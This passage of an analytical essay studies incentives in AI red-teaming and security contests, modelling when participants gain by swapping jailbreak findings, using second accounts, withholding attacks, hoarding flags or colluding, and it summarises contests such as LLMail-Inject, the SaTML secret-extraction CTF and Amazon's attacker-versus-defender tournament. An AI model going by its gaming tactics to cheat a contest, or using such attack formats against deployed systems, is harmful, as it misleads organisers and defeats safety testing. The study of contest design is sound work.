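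Code4rena also pays two bonuses, each worth 10% of the pool for medium- and high-risk bugs. One goes to the person or team with the most valid bugs, weighted by severity. Duplicates count in full, so pooling findings helps. The other rewards rare bugs by dividing each bug's score by its number of finders, and it ignores bugs with five or more submissions. If two competitors swap one unique bug each, their scores for this bonus don't change. If each bug already had two finders, the swap raises both competitors' scores from those bugs by a third. If each already had four, the swap brings both bugs to five submissions, so neither counts toward the bonus.

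### Second accounts

Ana doesn't need Ben if she can open a second account. If she submits a finding from both accounts, the number of holders rises from n to n + 1 and she earns 2f(n + 1) instead of f(n). This pays if 2f(n + 1) > f(n), the same condition as for a swap. In the proportional pool, someone who copied her own 100 breaks into a second account would have earned about $968 instead of $500.

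An outsider can use the test to check platforms' claims. HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules* uses the 0.9 formula and states that several accounts won't earn more money than one. That is true if only one person has found the bug, because a second account lowers their total from 1 point to 0.9. But if somebody else has found it too, a second account raises the cheater's total from 0.45 points to 0.54.

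But HackenProof's worked example divides each reward by the number of finders a second time. If the platform pays that way, using a second account also loses money when one other person has found the bug, and gains only about 1% when two others have. The gain rises to about 15% with three others and 25% with four, so the promise would still be false for common bugs.

Drastic Watermelon calculates that under the 0.9 formula, submitting the same bug from extra accounts gains someone at most about 0.124 points. This happens, for example, when someone uses three accounts to submit a bug that two other people have found, and gets 0.39 points instead of 0.27. Part of the gain comes from honest finders. If three of them have found the same bug as someone who adds a second account, each drops from 0.182 points to 0.131, a loss of 28%. The cheat has to guess correctly that others have found the bug,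 because duplicating a unique one loses points.

### The halving rule

The simplest formula that fails the test for every number of holders halves each person's pay for each additional holder. A sole finder might earn $100, two finders $50 each and three finders $25 each. If two people swap unique findings, each still earns $100, now as two payments of $50. One person who submits the same finding from two accounts also earns $100 in total, but using three accounts earns only $75.

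TrueBit, a system for checking computations done outside a blockchain, used this rule. Its designers planted errors and offered a jackpot to whoever caught one. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), k people who catch the same error each receive the jackpot divided by 2^(k−1), scaled for the difficulty of the task. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) derives the formula from the requirement that an extra account lower its owner's total reward. Strictly, the first extra account leaves the total unchanged and only further ones lower it, so a designer who wants to penalize the first one has to cut each payment by slightly more than half.

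The halving has to apply to prize money. If an organiser halves points and then divides a fixed pot in proportion to them, sharing still brings a small gain. Suppose Ana has 10 of the 100 points in a $15,000 contest. She and Ben swap findings, each of which one other contestant also has. Ana's points don't change, but the contest total falls by half a point, so her share rises from $1,500 to about $1,508. To remove this gain, the organiser must fix the price of a finding in advance and keep any money the formula doesn't pay out. The rule also leaves almost no reward for reporting common flaws, which is a drawback for the organiser.

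Schemes other than halving can also remove the gain from swapping findings. *Argus* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents a reward scheme for people who report pirated films and other content, and requires that nobody can raise their total by filing further reports under false names. This condition allows early reporters to earn more than late ones. Applied to a swap, it means the second holder of a finding can't be paid more than the first holder loses when the copy arrives. Two people who swap equally common findings then gain nothing, even if the first finder keeps most of the money.

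Bug bounties that pay only the first person to report a flaw are an extreme case, since later reports of the same flaw earn nothing. Even so, *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of submissions. It attributes them to competition between researchers, who may spend weeks on a bug that someone else reports first.

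An organiser might prefer to pay Ana openly for helping Ben, for instance with a bonus whenever another participant credits her. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, prove that this runs into the same problem as second accounts. If the organiser can't tell whether Ben is a real person or Ana's other account, and the rule must neither punish honest credit nor reward fake credit, then the bonus can't exceed the cost of lying, so it has to be zero where lying is free.

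### Prizes for a complete set

The test applies to one finding at a time, so it doesn't cover Gray Swan's first-break bounties, which paid $300 to the first person to break a given model on every target behaviour in a wave. In a wave with nine behaviours, someone who broke the model on only eight earned no bounty.

Suppose Ana has broken a model on five behaviours and Ben has broken it on the other four. Neither qualifies for the $300 prize alone. If Ben gives Ana his four attacks and she submits them before anyone else breaks all nine, she wins the prize and can pay him half. A competitor who has broken eight behaviours and has no rival close behind can wait for the ninth attack. If a rival also has eight, the ninth attack could be worth buying for up to $300, compared with the roughly $5 it is worth in the proportional pool.

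Each wave had one bounty for each of up to 22 models, worth up to $6,600 in total. A pair could therefore also divide the models between them and pool their attacks on each. They would need to cover most of the behaviours early, since another participant could finish first. These bounties gave participants with different skills a stronger reason to cooperate than any other prize in the agent challenge.

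### Prizes for rank

Half the prize money in the agent challenge depended on rank. With prizes like these, Ana has to consider who receives her attack as well as how many people have it.

In LLMail-Inject, Microsoft paid only the four teams with the most points: $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Suppose the top two teams are far ahead, another team is third with 315,000 points, Ana's is fourth with 300,000 and Ben's is fifth with 290,000. If Ana's and Ben's teams swap one sole solution each, both gain 22,355 points. Ana's team moves up to third, but Ben's reaches only 312,355 and still wins nothing. If they swap two each, both overtake the team that was third, which drops to fifth and wins nothing. Ana's team then wins $2,000 and Ben's wins $1,000.

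The top two teams cannot both win more by swapping findings, because their combined prize is $7,000 either way. Helping a close rival can cost the leader $1,000. A participant in 60th place of 100 could gain from a swap, because her partner is only one of many people who might overtake her, and a few extra breaks could lift both of them past dozens of others.

Speed can affect a competitor's rank even when nobody needs more breaks. Gray Swan's profile of one competitor in agent red-teaming lists him as tied for first with 924 unique breaks and fourth on speed. At least four people must have reached that total, probably because they had nothing left to break. A shared attack would have added nothing to their totals, but it could have saved one of them enough time to move up a place.

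The over-refusal prize was flatter and paid $500 to everyone in the top 20. Someone in fifth place could therefore help a friend climb from 30th to 15th without losing any money, but the person in 20th place would drop to 21st and lose the $500.

Rank prizes can also reward splitting the same work between two accounts. Zanolini and Le applied the prize schedule of a 2026 programming challenge to the record of one of its tracks, which had 24 eligible participants. The winner of one prize period had made enough separate improvements to take both first and second prize under two names, for $9,600 instead of $6,000. Participants could also have gained by pooling their work. The best-placed pair could have earned $3,286 more between them by submitting everything under one name. Zanolini and Le don't claim that anyone did either. The challenge published every accepted improvement, so secrecy wasn't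 an issue, but a red-teaming contest with steep rank prizes has the same weakness.

### Whether partners can trust each other

A profitable swap can still fail if one side doesn't deliver. In the LLMail-Inject example, Ana's team does best if it receives Ben's solution and keeps its own secret.

| What happens | Points for Ana's team |
|---|---|
| It receives a solution and gives nothing | 61,455 |
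| Both teams share | 56,355 |
| Neither team shares | 34,000 |
| It gives its solution and receives nothing | 28,900 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each team scores more by not sharing, whatever the other does, yet both score more if both share than if neither does. In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), economist Eric von Hippel used the same model to explain why engineers at competing companies give each other technical advice. R is what a piece of know-how is worth to a firm after a trade, and ΔR is the extra it would have been worth if the firm had not shared it. Trading pays in the long run if R is greater than ΔR. In the notation used here, R is f(n + 1) and R + ΔR is f(n), so his condition is the same as the test for a swap.

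Von Hippel interviewed managers at American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. All ten firms in his main sample reported trading know-how, sometimes with direct rivals, and some trained competitors' workers for free. The only firm that didn't trade was one he added because others had named it as an exception. Nobody kept an exact count of favours, but people expected them to be returned and stopped dealing with those who had nothing to offer.

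Red-teaming competitors who meet in one contest after another are probably in a similar position. Someone who takes an attack from a friend and gives nothing back gains once but loses a partner for the next contest. Two strangers in a single contest have less reason to trust each other, though they can reduce the risk by swapping one attack at a time.

Von Hippel's aerospace interviewees described something closer to a contest for rank. Engineers at rival firms normally shared know-how freely, but when a competition for an important government contract was approaching, they stopped sharing anything that might affect the result. They started again once the government had awarded the contract.

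## When does withholding a finding pay?

In the simplest kind of contest, submissions are private, the models stay the same until the close, and an early submission never scores less than a late one. A participant can then submit an attack to the organisers while keeping it from her rivals, and she gains nothing by waiting. If she does wait, she may lose a first-break bonus or a tie-break on speed. In the agent challenge, she could even have lost her whole payment from a proportional pool, because only the first 15,000 breaks counted.

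Withholding a finding can pay if developers fix flaws between rounds, if rivals can see the scores, if the contest will be repeated, or if someone outside it wants to buy the attack.

### A model of waiting

The model here is illustrative, and so are its amounts. Ana has one working attack. If she submits it now, she earns v1, but the developer fixes the flaw before the next round with probability r. The next round pays v2 for the same attack unless a rival gets there first, which happens with probability d. Her average earnings are:

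- if she submits now, v1 + (1 − r)(1 − d)v2
- if she waits, (1 − d)v2

Waiting pays more when

v1 < r(1 − d)v2.

With v1 = $200, v2 = $5,000, r = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the right side is $1,750, so Ana should wait. If r = 0, she can submit the attack now and use it again later, so withholding never pays.

| Case | Submit now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | $1,950 | $3,500 |
| No chance of a fix (r = 0) | $3,700 | $3,500 |
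| A rival almost certain to get there first (d = 0.95) | $325 | $250 |
| A smaller later prize (v2 = $500) | $375 | $350 |

In the first case, waiting is better if the chance of a fix is above about 6%. A speed bonus does little to change that. If Ana could also collect a $300 first-break bounty by submitting now, v1 would rise to $500, still far below $1,750.

Even without a fix, submitting can prevent the later payment, because the organisers might publish the attack or the next buyer might pay only for previously unreported attacks. The model works the same way if r includes these possibilities.

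A longer wait also makes withholding less worthwhile, because rivals have more time to find the attack. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of finding it each month, and the next contest is a year away. Ana then has only about a 1.4% chance of still being first, and the right side falls to about $35. If the rival's monthly chance is 2%, the right side is about $1,960. Participants therefore have the most reason to withhold the attacks that others are least likely to find, which are also the ones a developer is least likely to hear about from anyone else.

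Spare attacks are the easiest to withhold. In the agent challenge, a second attack that did the same job as the first earned nothing, so v1 is zero for a spare attack. It is worth keeping if there is any chance that submitting it would spoil a later payment. Even a participant with no plans for it has little reason to spend time submitting it.

### Contests that come round again

Google's Pwnium, a contest for attacks on its Chrome software, took place on one day a year at a security conference. Willis (2015), in *Pwnium V*, thought a researcher who found a contest-worthy chain of bugs was highly likely to wait for the next event. Waiting left Chrome's users at risk, and the researcher risked a "bug collision", in which somebody else found the same bug. Google replaced the annual event with rewards of up to $50,000 that were available all year.

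In the model, a constant reward makes v1 equal to v2, so r(1 − d) can't exceed 1 and waiting can't pay. Willis was describing researchers' incentives, though, and didn't report how many bugs they had held back. He also gave other reasons for the change, including the burden on researchers of having to attend in person.

Red-teaming contests are now held much more often than Pwnium was, and their prize pools vary widely. Someone who found a strong technique in the summer of 2026 had a reason to save it if she expected a contest that autumn with a prize pool as large as Indirect Prompt Injection Black's. But her share would also depend on how many good competitors the larger pool attracted.

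New scenarios and models make saving an attack riskier, because it may not work on them. Suppose Ana thinks her attack has a 20% chance of surviving the change. The later prize is worth $1,000 to her instead of $5,000, and the right side falls from $1,750 to $350, which is still more than $200. Changing the targets would remove her reason to wait only if she put the attack's chance of surviving below about 11%. A general technique is more likely to survive than a prompt written for one scenario, so changing the targets probably leads competitors to submit narrow attacks sooner than general ones.

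Outside buyers can have the same effect as a richer later round. Suppose Ana's attack would earn her about $106 from a proportional pool, and she thinks it has a 2% chance of qualifying for Anthropic's top bounty of $35,000, an expected value of $700. Let r now be the chance that submitting to the contest makes her attack no longer novel. If r and d are again 0.5 and 0.3, the right side is $245, which is more than $106, so she does better by going to Anthropic first.

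Career interests can favor either submitting a finding or withholding it. A good place on a leaderboard may help a participant find a job, which makes submitting more valuable. A participant who already sells red-teaming services has more reason to keep her best technique for clients, especially if they would otherwise get it from the contest.

### Flag hoarding

Organisers of capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) have dealt with withholding for longer than organisers of AI red-teaming competitions. In a CTF, a team that solves a task finds a secret text, the flag, and enters it on a website to score points. Some teams hoard flags, which means they wait to enter flags they have already found.

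A public scoreboard gives teams a reason to withhold a finding until just before the competition closes. If the second-place team enters a flag at noon and takes the lead, its rivals know they have to work through the afternoon. If it waits until five minutes before the close, they have no time to respond. The delay also keeps them from learning that the task is solvable.

RITSEC, the security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, banned hoarding in its 2026 contest and required teams to enter each flag as soon as they had it, so that everyone would know their standing. Penalties for breaking the rules included score freezes, lost points and bans. Hack Club FERI's *Rules* contain a similar ban for a contest between individuals.

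RITSEC's scoring formula did nothing to discourage teams from hoarding flags. Most tasks started at 500 points and lost value as more teams solved them, down to a minimum of 10. Early solvers lost points along with everyone else, so a team's points didn't depend on when it entered the flag. The published tie-break favoured the team whose last solve was most recent. That may be a mistake, because it rewards the delay that the rules forbid.

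A hoarding ban is hard to enforce directly, since the organisers see when a team submits a flag but not when the team found it. RITSEC's ban did help the organisers enforce a separate rule against having AI solve tasks. The contest's challenges lead explains on sylvie.fyi that they looked for suspiciously fast solutions. A team that entered several flags in quick succession could not excuse itself by claiming it had found them earlier and held on to them, because that also broke the rules. The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams for using AI, but the post mentions no disqualifications for hoarding, so it gives little indication of whether the ban made teams submit sooner.

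A red-teaming platform such as the Arena can more easily enforce a ban on withholding, because participants test their attacks on it. Its records can show that an attack worked on Monday even if the participant didn't ask for judging until Friday, though not what she tried at home on another model.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, uses points instead of a ban in its eCTF, where student teams design a secure system and then attack one another's designs. According to MITRE's *Scoring System*, the first team to capture a flag receives a bonus to discourage hoarding. Later teams share the flag's points with the first, but their shares shrink with each hour after the first capture.

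But a flag also gains value until somebody captures it, so a team that could capture it now has a reason to wait. Suppose a flag gains 10 points an hour, and a team that loses the race to capture it forgoes 50 points and a 50-point bonus. Waiting one more hour is worthwhile if the chance that a rival captures the flag in that hour is below about 9%. Without the bonus, the limit would be about 17%. The bonus therefore makes waiting less attractive but doesn't stop a team that is confident it is well ahead. Waiting also lets the team that built the system earn points for every hour its flag remains safe.

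Contests can also reward an attack repeatedly. Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era* describes a CTF that gave every service new flags at the start of each "tick", or scoring period. A team that withheld a working attack for ten ticks gave up ten chances to steal a flag from each opponent. But using the attack could alert the victims and lead them to repair the flaw, so a team might still save its best attack for the end.

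Organisers can also hide the scores. CTFd's *success guide* explains how to freeze the public scoreboard before a contest ends, for instance to create suspense about the winner. Once the freeze begins, a team can submit a flag without revealing anything to its rivals, so it has no need to hoard. However, a team that finds a flag an hour before the freeze may now benefit from holding it until the freeze begins.

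The developers of rCTF, another CTF platform, reject both freezes and first-solve bonuses. Their *Things we will not implement* argues that teams use the standings to decide what to work on, and that first-solve bonuses reward a team's size, its time zone and its availability at the opening minute. The second objection also applies to the agent challenge, because its Saturday releases favoured people who were free that day. Making the bonus large enough to deter withholding also increases this advantage.

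### A prize for the shortest prompt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran a contest with 40 challenges and over 500 participants. Its rules gave participants a reason to keep submitting after their first success. On each challenge, the shortest successful prompt won $200, and competitors could "steal" the prize by finding a shorter one. A successful prompt also scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (words or parts of words). Nasr and colleagues wanted this deduction to encourage innovation and bring in more and better data.

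A prize for the shortest attack makes a second attack worth submitting if it is shorter than the first. But the prize can also reward waiting if rivals can see the length they have to beat, because an early submission gives them a target. Suppose the prize is $200 and Ana has a 40-token prompt. The chance that somebody will beat it is 60% if she submits now, but only 20% if she waits until the last few minutes. Her expected winnings are $80 if she submits now and $160 if she waits.

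Waiting until the end is also risky because the judging may go wrong. The automatic checks in this contest sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals. A participant who submits in the last few minutes may be able to appeal, but she can't rewrite an attack that actually fails.

Token count affected the overall ranking much less than the number of challenges solved. Cutting ten tokens from a prompt added ten points, while solving another challenge added nearly 5,000. But if two leaders had solved the same number of challenges, a few tokens could decide who won $8,000 and who won $3,500. Either could then gain by withholding a shorter prompt so that the other didn't see a need to improve.

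### A tie-break on success rate

Some rules encourage participants to withhold doubtful attacks instead of their best ones. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry's trade association GSMA, participants have three or four 25-minute sessions, each with a different model. A submission succeeds if at least two of three judges approve it. The participant with the most successes ranks highest. Ties go first to the participant with the higher share of successful submissions, then to the one whose last success came earlier.

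Failed submissions count against participants who are tied, despite the rule of "no penalty for failed attempts". Ties are likely because nobody can complete many tasks in 75 to 100 minutes.

Suppose Ana has six successes from seven submissions and Ben has six from eight, so Ana is ahead on success rate. She has one more attack but doubts that the judges will accept it. If they reject it, her success rate falls to Ben's, and the higher place goes to whoever reached six first. If they accept it, she only keeps the lead over Ben that she already has. She should therefore withhold it unless she expects Ben to score again or has someone else to overtake. Because Ben is behind, he should submit anything that might work.

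The tie-break also rewards practising elsewhere. A participant can test ideas at home on publicly available models and bring only the attacks that worked. GSMA disqualifies anyone who tries to identify the model, so she can't be sure she practised on the right one, but many attacks work on more than one model. GSMA doesn't see her failed attempts at home, and her success rate partly reflects how much she practised and how well she can predict the judges.

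rCTF rejects penalties for failed submissions because honest teams mistype flags or submit near matches, and it recommends limiting how fast teams can submit instead. The case against penalties is stronger in red-teaming. A mistyped flag is of no use to anyone, while an attack that almost worked may show a developer where a model's defences are weak.

### When organisers hide successes

Organisers also decide what to keep secret, and hiding participants' successes from one another can make them try harder. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies contests in which the task may be impossible. Contestants must keep putting in effort to stay in the contest, and each failure makes them more pessimistic. The organiser has a fixed prize and wants just one success.

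If the organiser announces the first success at once and gives the winner the whole prize, contestants who hear no announcement learn that everybody else has failed too, and some give up. If the organiser keeps successes secret and still pays only the first, contestants worry that somebody has already won. Announcing successes and sharing the prize doesn't help either, because it encourages extra effort only after someone has succeeded.

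Combining secrecy with equal shares can work better. A contestant who has failed so far can't tell whether her rivals have failed too. If they have, the task may be impossible, but if one of them has succeeded, it is possible and she can still earn a share.

Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested this idea on 56 people, mostly recruited from a student pool. In each contest, two players competed for $40 and could each try twice, at $6 a try. There was an 80% chance that the task was possible. If it was possible, each try in one version had a 75% chance of success.

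In the model, if both players fail on their first try and know it, the chance that the task is possible drops to 20%. Another try is then worth $3.75 on average, less than it costs, so a player should stop. If results are secret and the players share the prize, a player who has failed once still puts the chance that her rival succeeded at 37.5%. Her second try is then worth about $7.97, more than it costs.

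Players behaved much as the theory predicts in this version. When results were secret and the prize was shared, the proportion who tried again was 60 percentage points higher than when both players knew they had failed and only the first success won a prize. When each try had a 25% chance of success, the theory predicted more effort in the public winner-takes-all contest, but the two designs drew about the same effort. The experiment supports the reasoning, but its task was drawing poker chips from a bag, which is very different from working on a jailbreak over several evenings.

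Whether secrecy is the better choice depends on four quantities. Write λ for a contestant's chance of success per hour if the task is possible, w for the prize, c for the cost of an hour's work and N for the number of contestants. Halac and colleagues consider contests in which an earlier success never earns less than a later one, and find that:

- if λw/2 < c, the organiser should announce the first success and give the winner everything
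- if λw/N > c, the organiser should hide all successes until the end and split the prize equally
- in between, the organiser should split the prize equally and announce when a certain number of people have succeeded, namely the largest n for which λw/n ≥ c

Suppose 100 people compete for a $25,000 prize, an hour's work costs each of them $50, and each has a 1% chance of success per hour if a jailbreak exists. Then λw is 1% of $25,000, or $250. Half of that is more than $50, but a hundredth of it is only $2.50, so neither extreme is best. The organiser should stay silent until five people have succeeded and then pay them $5,000 each. Full secrecy would be best only with fewer than five contestants, and almost all contests open to the public have more than that.

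Most jailbreak contests don't fit the model well. Competitors beat all 40 challenges in Nasr and colleagues' contest, and nine of the ten in HackAPrompt. Halac and colleagues point out that hiding successes has no benefit if everyone knows a task is possible. Hiding them also has no benefit if participants' approaches are so different that they can't learn anything from each other's failures. And an organiser who compares models wants many successes, not just one.

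The model fits a search for a universal jailbreak better, because the developer may need only one and nobody knows whether one exists. In the model, contestants become more pessimistic and can stop searching when they learn that nobody has won yet, as Anthropic announced in February 2025.

Hiding successes from rivals doesn't give participants a reason to hide them from the organiser. Halac and colleagues also consider a version in which only the contestant knows she has succeeded and can choose when to report it. In both the public winner-takes-all contest and the secret equal-sharing one, she can do no better than report it to the organiser at once. In the secret contest, she would rather not tell her rivals if λw/N is at least c, because the news would encourage them to keep trying and so reduce her expected share. But the model covers a single contest with no outside buyers. If Ana expects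 $5,000 from a later round and thinks submitting now will lead to a fix, she still has a reason to wait.

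## How do stages, seeding and elimination change what participants reveal?

Many competitions have more than one stage, so a participant who finds an attack early has to decide when to use it. Fixes between stages give her a reason to wait, as fixes between contests do. A rule that resets everyone's score to zero can have the same effect.

### Waves and practice phases

Weekly waves give participants little reason to wait to use a technique. In Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge, an early break could count towards both that wave's leaderboard and the overall one, and participants didn't need a minimum score to enter the next wave. A participant could save a technique for the next wave's target behaviours, but she would miss the breaks it could have earned her that week.

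CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a game in three acts, offered the top scorers $10,000 in the first act, $20,000 in the second and $70,000 in the last. Players could enter all three acts, and the last opened after the others had closed. A player with a strong technique had reason to save it for the last act only if using it earlier would teach her rivals something or lead CrowdStrike to strengthen the agents.

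In the capture-the-flag event at SaTML 2024, teams first built defences to stop a model from revealing a secret string, then attacked one another's defences. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* that attackers had a reconnaissance phase to practise freely on all 44 defences, which held random secrets. In the evaluation phase, each defence kept one fixed secret and attackers lost points for every chat.

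A team that guessed a secret scored 1,050 points minus 50 for each chat it had used, plus an early bonus of up to 200. As in LLMail-Inject, the total then fell by 15% for every team that had solved the same defence. Before that reduction and any bonus, a team that used one chat had 1,000 points and a team that used 21 had none. Teams therefore scored best if they made their mistakes during reconnaissance.

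This format made attackers hold back their findings, because attacks earned no points until the evaluation phase opened on 4 February. The organisers could still see the attacks, since the platform logged chats from both phases. Debenedetti and colleagues published 137,063 of these chats, including 5,461 in which a team extracted a secret. The defences stayed the same throughout, so teams could test an attack early without risking a fix that blocked it.

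The log recorded a chat as successful only if the team entered the correct secret, so a team that extracted a secret but didn't enter it would appear to have failed. Debenedetti and colleagues checked a sample and found that such cases were rare.

Teams with attacks ready from reconnaissance had a reason to use them as soon as scoring began. To reduce this rush, the organisers let the bonus decline gradually over the first 96 hours. The second team to solve a defence, if it did so six hours after the start, received 187.5 bonus points, compared with 100 under the normal rule. SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF reports that the organisers also delayed the start by a day so they could watch the first few hours.

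### Attackers against defenders

Amazon's Nova AI Challenge gave attackers a much stronger reason to save attacks for later rounds, because the defenders could learn from each round. Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, describe a contest in which five university teams built AI coding assistants and five built programs to attack them. In each of three tournaments, every attacker had 200 conversations with every defender. An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote code with security flaws or helped with a cyberattack.

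Between tournaments, defenders trained their systems on the attacks they had faced. The more often an attacker succeeded, the more examples of its work defenders could learn from. Sahai and colleagues think this explains why the rankings changed so much from one tournament to the next. They suggest holding tournaments more often and averaging the results, partly so that teams have no incentive to hold back their best techniques. They don't report that any team held techniques back.

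The attackers' scores, which combine success rate and variety, leave the question open.

| Attacker's place | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42.3 | 36.4 | 55.9 |
| Second | 36.4 | 34.9 | 22.6 |
| Third | 29.5 | 32.4 | 18.0 |
| Fourth | 27.8 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
| Fifth | 14.0 | 25.8 | 12.3 |

In the third tournament, one attacking team scored more than twice as much as any other. It may have held back a technique until then or invented a new one, or the defenders may have trained mostly on other teams' attacks. Amazon anonymised the teams and shuffled their labels between tables, so outsiders can't check how that team did earlier.

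Amazon would also have had trouble spotting a saved attack, because some attacking teams could find out that an attack worked without sending it to a real defender. Several built their own practice targets, and one trained a stand-in for its opponents on data from earlier tournaments. On the SaTML platform, by contrast, practising against a real defence left a record.

From the second tournament onwards, attackers had 200 unscored conversations with each defender before the scored round. Teams couldn't change their programs by hand between the unscored conversations and the scored round, but the programs could adapt automatically. The practice helped an attacker choose among the techniques its team had included, but didn't make it use any the team had left out.

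The scoring encouraged attackers to use more than one technique, because Amazon multiplied an attacker's success rate by a measure of how much its successful conversations differed. In one match-up in the third tournament, an attacker succeeded 19% of the time but had a diversity score of 60 out of 100, which reduced its score to about 11.4.

Four of the five teams on each side reached the final, where expert judges reviewed a random sample of attacks and considered, among other things, how novel the techniques were. An attacking team confident of finishing in the top four therefore had reason to save its best idea for the final, because defenders wouldn't have trained on it and the judges might give it credit for novelty.

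Attackers competed for rank only with other attackers, and defenders only with other defenders, so an attacker could in principle have helped a defender without helping a rival. In the third tournament, the leading attacker succeeded in 123 of its 200 conversations with the fourth-placed defender. If it had deliberately failed in all 123, its score would have dropped from 55.9 to 44.5, still about twice the runner-up's. Under the published formula, the defender would have risen from fourth place to first, by a fraction of a point, and Amazon would have received 123 fewer successful attacks. Nothing suggests that any team did this. Amazon shuffled the teams' identities in each tournament so that teams didn't know whom they were facing.

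### Qualifying cuts

Some organisers use an early stage to select participants for a later one. In 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence and NIST, the US standards agency, used an online qualifier to choose people for an in-person red-teaming exercise.

Suppose Ana has 45 working attacks in a qualifier and needs only 30 to reach the final. The final uses the same models, and everyone starts with a score of zero. Before it begins, developers fix half of the flaws they learned about in the qualifier. If Ana submits all 45 attacks, she can expect 22.5 of them to work in the final. If she submits 30 and saves 15, she can expect 30 to work, and the developers don't learn about the 15 she saved until the final.

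If scores carry over in full, Ana should submit all 45 attacks, because the spare ones will count towards her final result even if developers fix the flaws the next day.

Organisers could also carry over a share c of each score to the final. If developers fix a flaw with probability r, and an old attack can score again in the final if it still works, submitting an attack now earns c + (1 − r) points on average, while saving it earns 1. Saving therefore earns more if c < r, which is the withholding model from the previous section with no risk from rivals. When developers fix half of the flaws, carrying over 40% of the points leaves a reason to save attacks, but carrying over 60% removes it. If the final doesn't accept attacks from the qualifier at all, r is effectively 1, and the organisers have to carry over all the points to remove that reason.

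Ana usually won't know how many attacks she needs to qualify. Suppose a place in the final is worth $2,000 to her on average, and each extra attack that works there is worth another $40. With a 50% chance of a fix, submitting a spare attack in the qualifier costs her $20 on average. She should submit it if it raises her chance of qualifying by more than one percentage point. A live leaderboard would let her see when she has enough. If she can't see the scores, she has to submit more to be safe.

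Two participants who are both sure of advancing don't need an agreement to stop trying. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, recall a 1982 World Cup football match between West Germany and Austria in which a narrow West German win would advance both teams and eliminate Algeria. West Germany scored early, and neither side made much effort after that. Many fans suspected a deal, but nobody formally investigated. In a red-teaming qualifier, two leaders who stop submitting would be even harder to accuse, because they might have run out of ideas.

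### Knockouts

In a knockout, two participants might attack the same models for a week, with the one who scores more breaks advancing. No AI red-teaming competition appears to have used this format, so arguments for or against it rest on theory and on experience in sport.

The most obvious drawback of elimination is that it reduces the amount of testing. A knockout with 64 entrants has 63 matches of two people each, or 126 participant-rounds, compared with 384 if all 64 took part in all six rounds. The organisers therefore lose about two-thirds of the testing effort, and half of the entrants leave after the first round.

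The loss of findings may be smaller, because the best attackers should stay longest. Suppose eight entrants find ten attacks a round and the other 56 find two. If everyone competed in all six rounds, they would find 1,152 attacks. In a knockout where the top eight don't meet until the quarter-finals and always beat the others, they would find 556. The organisers would lose 52% of the findings instead of 67%, though they would also lose any unusual ideas that a weaker entrant might have had in the third week.

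A knockout also affects how much the remaining participants reveal. Suppose Ana and Ben each hold 12 attacks, nobody else manages more than three in a round, and everyone can see the scores. If the draw pairs Ana with Ben in the first round, neither can safely hold anything back, and the organisers get all 24 attacks in a week. If both face weaker opponents, each needs only four attacks to go through, so the organisers get eight and have to wait for the other 16.

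An early match between Ana and Ben gets their attacks to the developers sooner, but it eliminates one of them with up to five rounds left. The developers lose any new attacks that person would have found, which matters less if both had already found nearly everything they were going to find.

### Seeding

Sports organisers seed a draw to keep the strongest competitors apart until the late rounds. In red-teaming, this would give the people with the most attacks the easiest early opponents, so they could save most of their attacks. A random draw would sometimes pair two of them in the first round, which would lead them to reveal more of their attacks.

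Seeding can also reward a weak performance in an earlier stage. At the 2012 Olympics, badminton pairs first played in groups, and their results decided their places in a knockout. Schneider and colleagues explain that an upset left one of the world's best pairs with a low seed. Other pairs then preferred a low seed, so that they would meet this pair as late as possible. Officials disqualified four pairs for trying to lose.

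A red-teaming contest could create the same incentive. Suppose eight people qualify for a knockout in which the first seed plays the eighth. Cara, the best attacker, is seeded eighth after a bad week. Ana has a 30% chance of beating Cara and a 70% chance of beating anyone else. Cara has an 80% chance of beating anyone other than Ana.

If Ana wins the qualifier, she has to beat Cara and then two other people. Her chance of winning the title is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%. If she comes second, she and Cara are in opposite halves of the draw. Ana has a 49% chance of reaching the final and Cara has a 64% chance. Ana's chance of winning the title is then 0.49 × (0.64 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.7), or about 22%. She should try to finish second, even if that means keeping a few working attacks to herself.

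The badminton players had to lose in front of spectators, who could see it was deliberate, whereas Ana only has to stop submitting. Even if the platform's logs contain her spare attacks, the organisers would still have to work out why she never submitted them for judging.

Seeding by long-term record avoids this problem but can create another. *A paradox of tournament seeding* (2020) considers qualifiers in which organisers sort the successful teams into pots by their past records. A team that has already qualified may deliberately lose to an opponent with a poor record, so that this opponent takes the last place instead of a team ranked above the losing team. The losing team then has one fewer qualifier ranked above it and may move up to a better pot. In an open red-teaming qualifier, where Ana can't choose to lose to a particular person, she can get the same result by giving an attack to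 the person she wants to qualify. This kind of seeding may therefore encourage sharing more than withholding.

### How much can two colluders gain?

Two participants in a tournament can agree in advance who will win their match. Schneider and colleagues studied how much this can raise the chance that one of the two wins the tournament. They considered any rule that guarantees the title to a participant who beats everyone else, a property called Condorcet consistency.

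They prove with three players that no such rule can fully prevent collusion. Suppose Ana beats Ben, Ben beats Cara, and Cara beats Ana. Nobody is unbeaten, so the organisers have to choose a winner some other way, perhaps by drawing lots.

1. The three players' chances of winning add up to 100%. Each player belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' chances add up to 200%. At least one pair must therefore have a joint chance of no more than two-thirds.
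2. Suppose that pair is Ana and Ben. Ben has lost only to Ana.
3. If Ana loses to Ben on purpose, he is unbeaten and must win. The pair's joint chance rises from at most two-thirds to 1, a gain of at least one-third.

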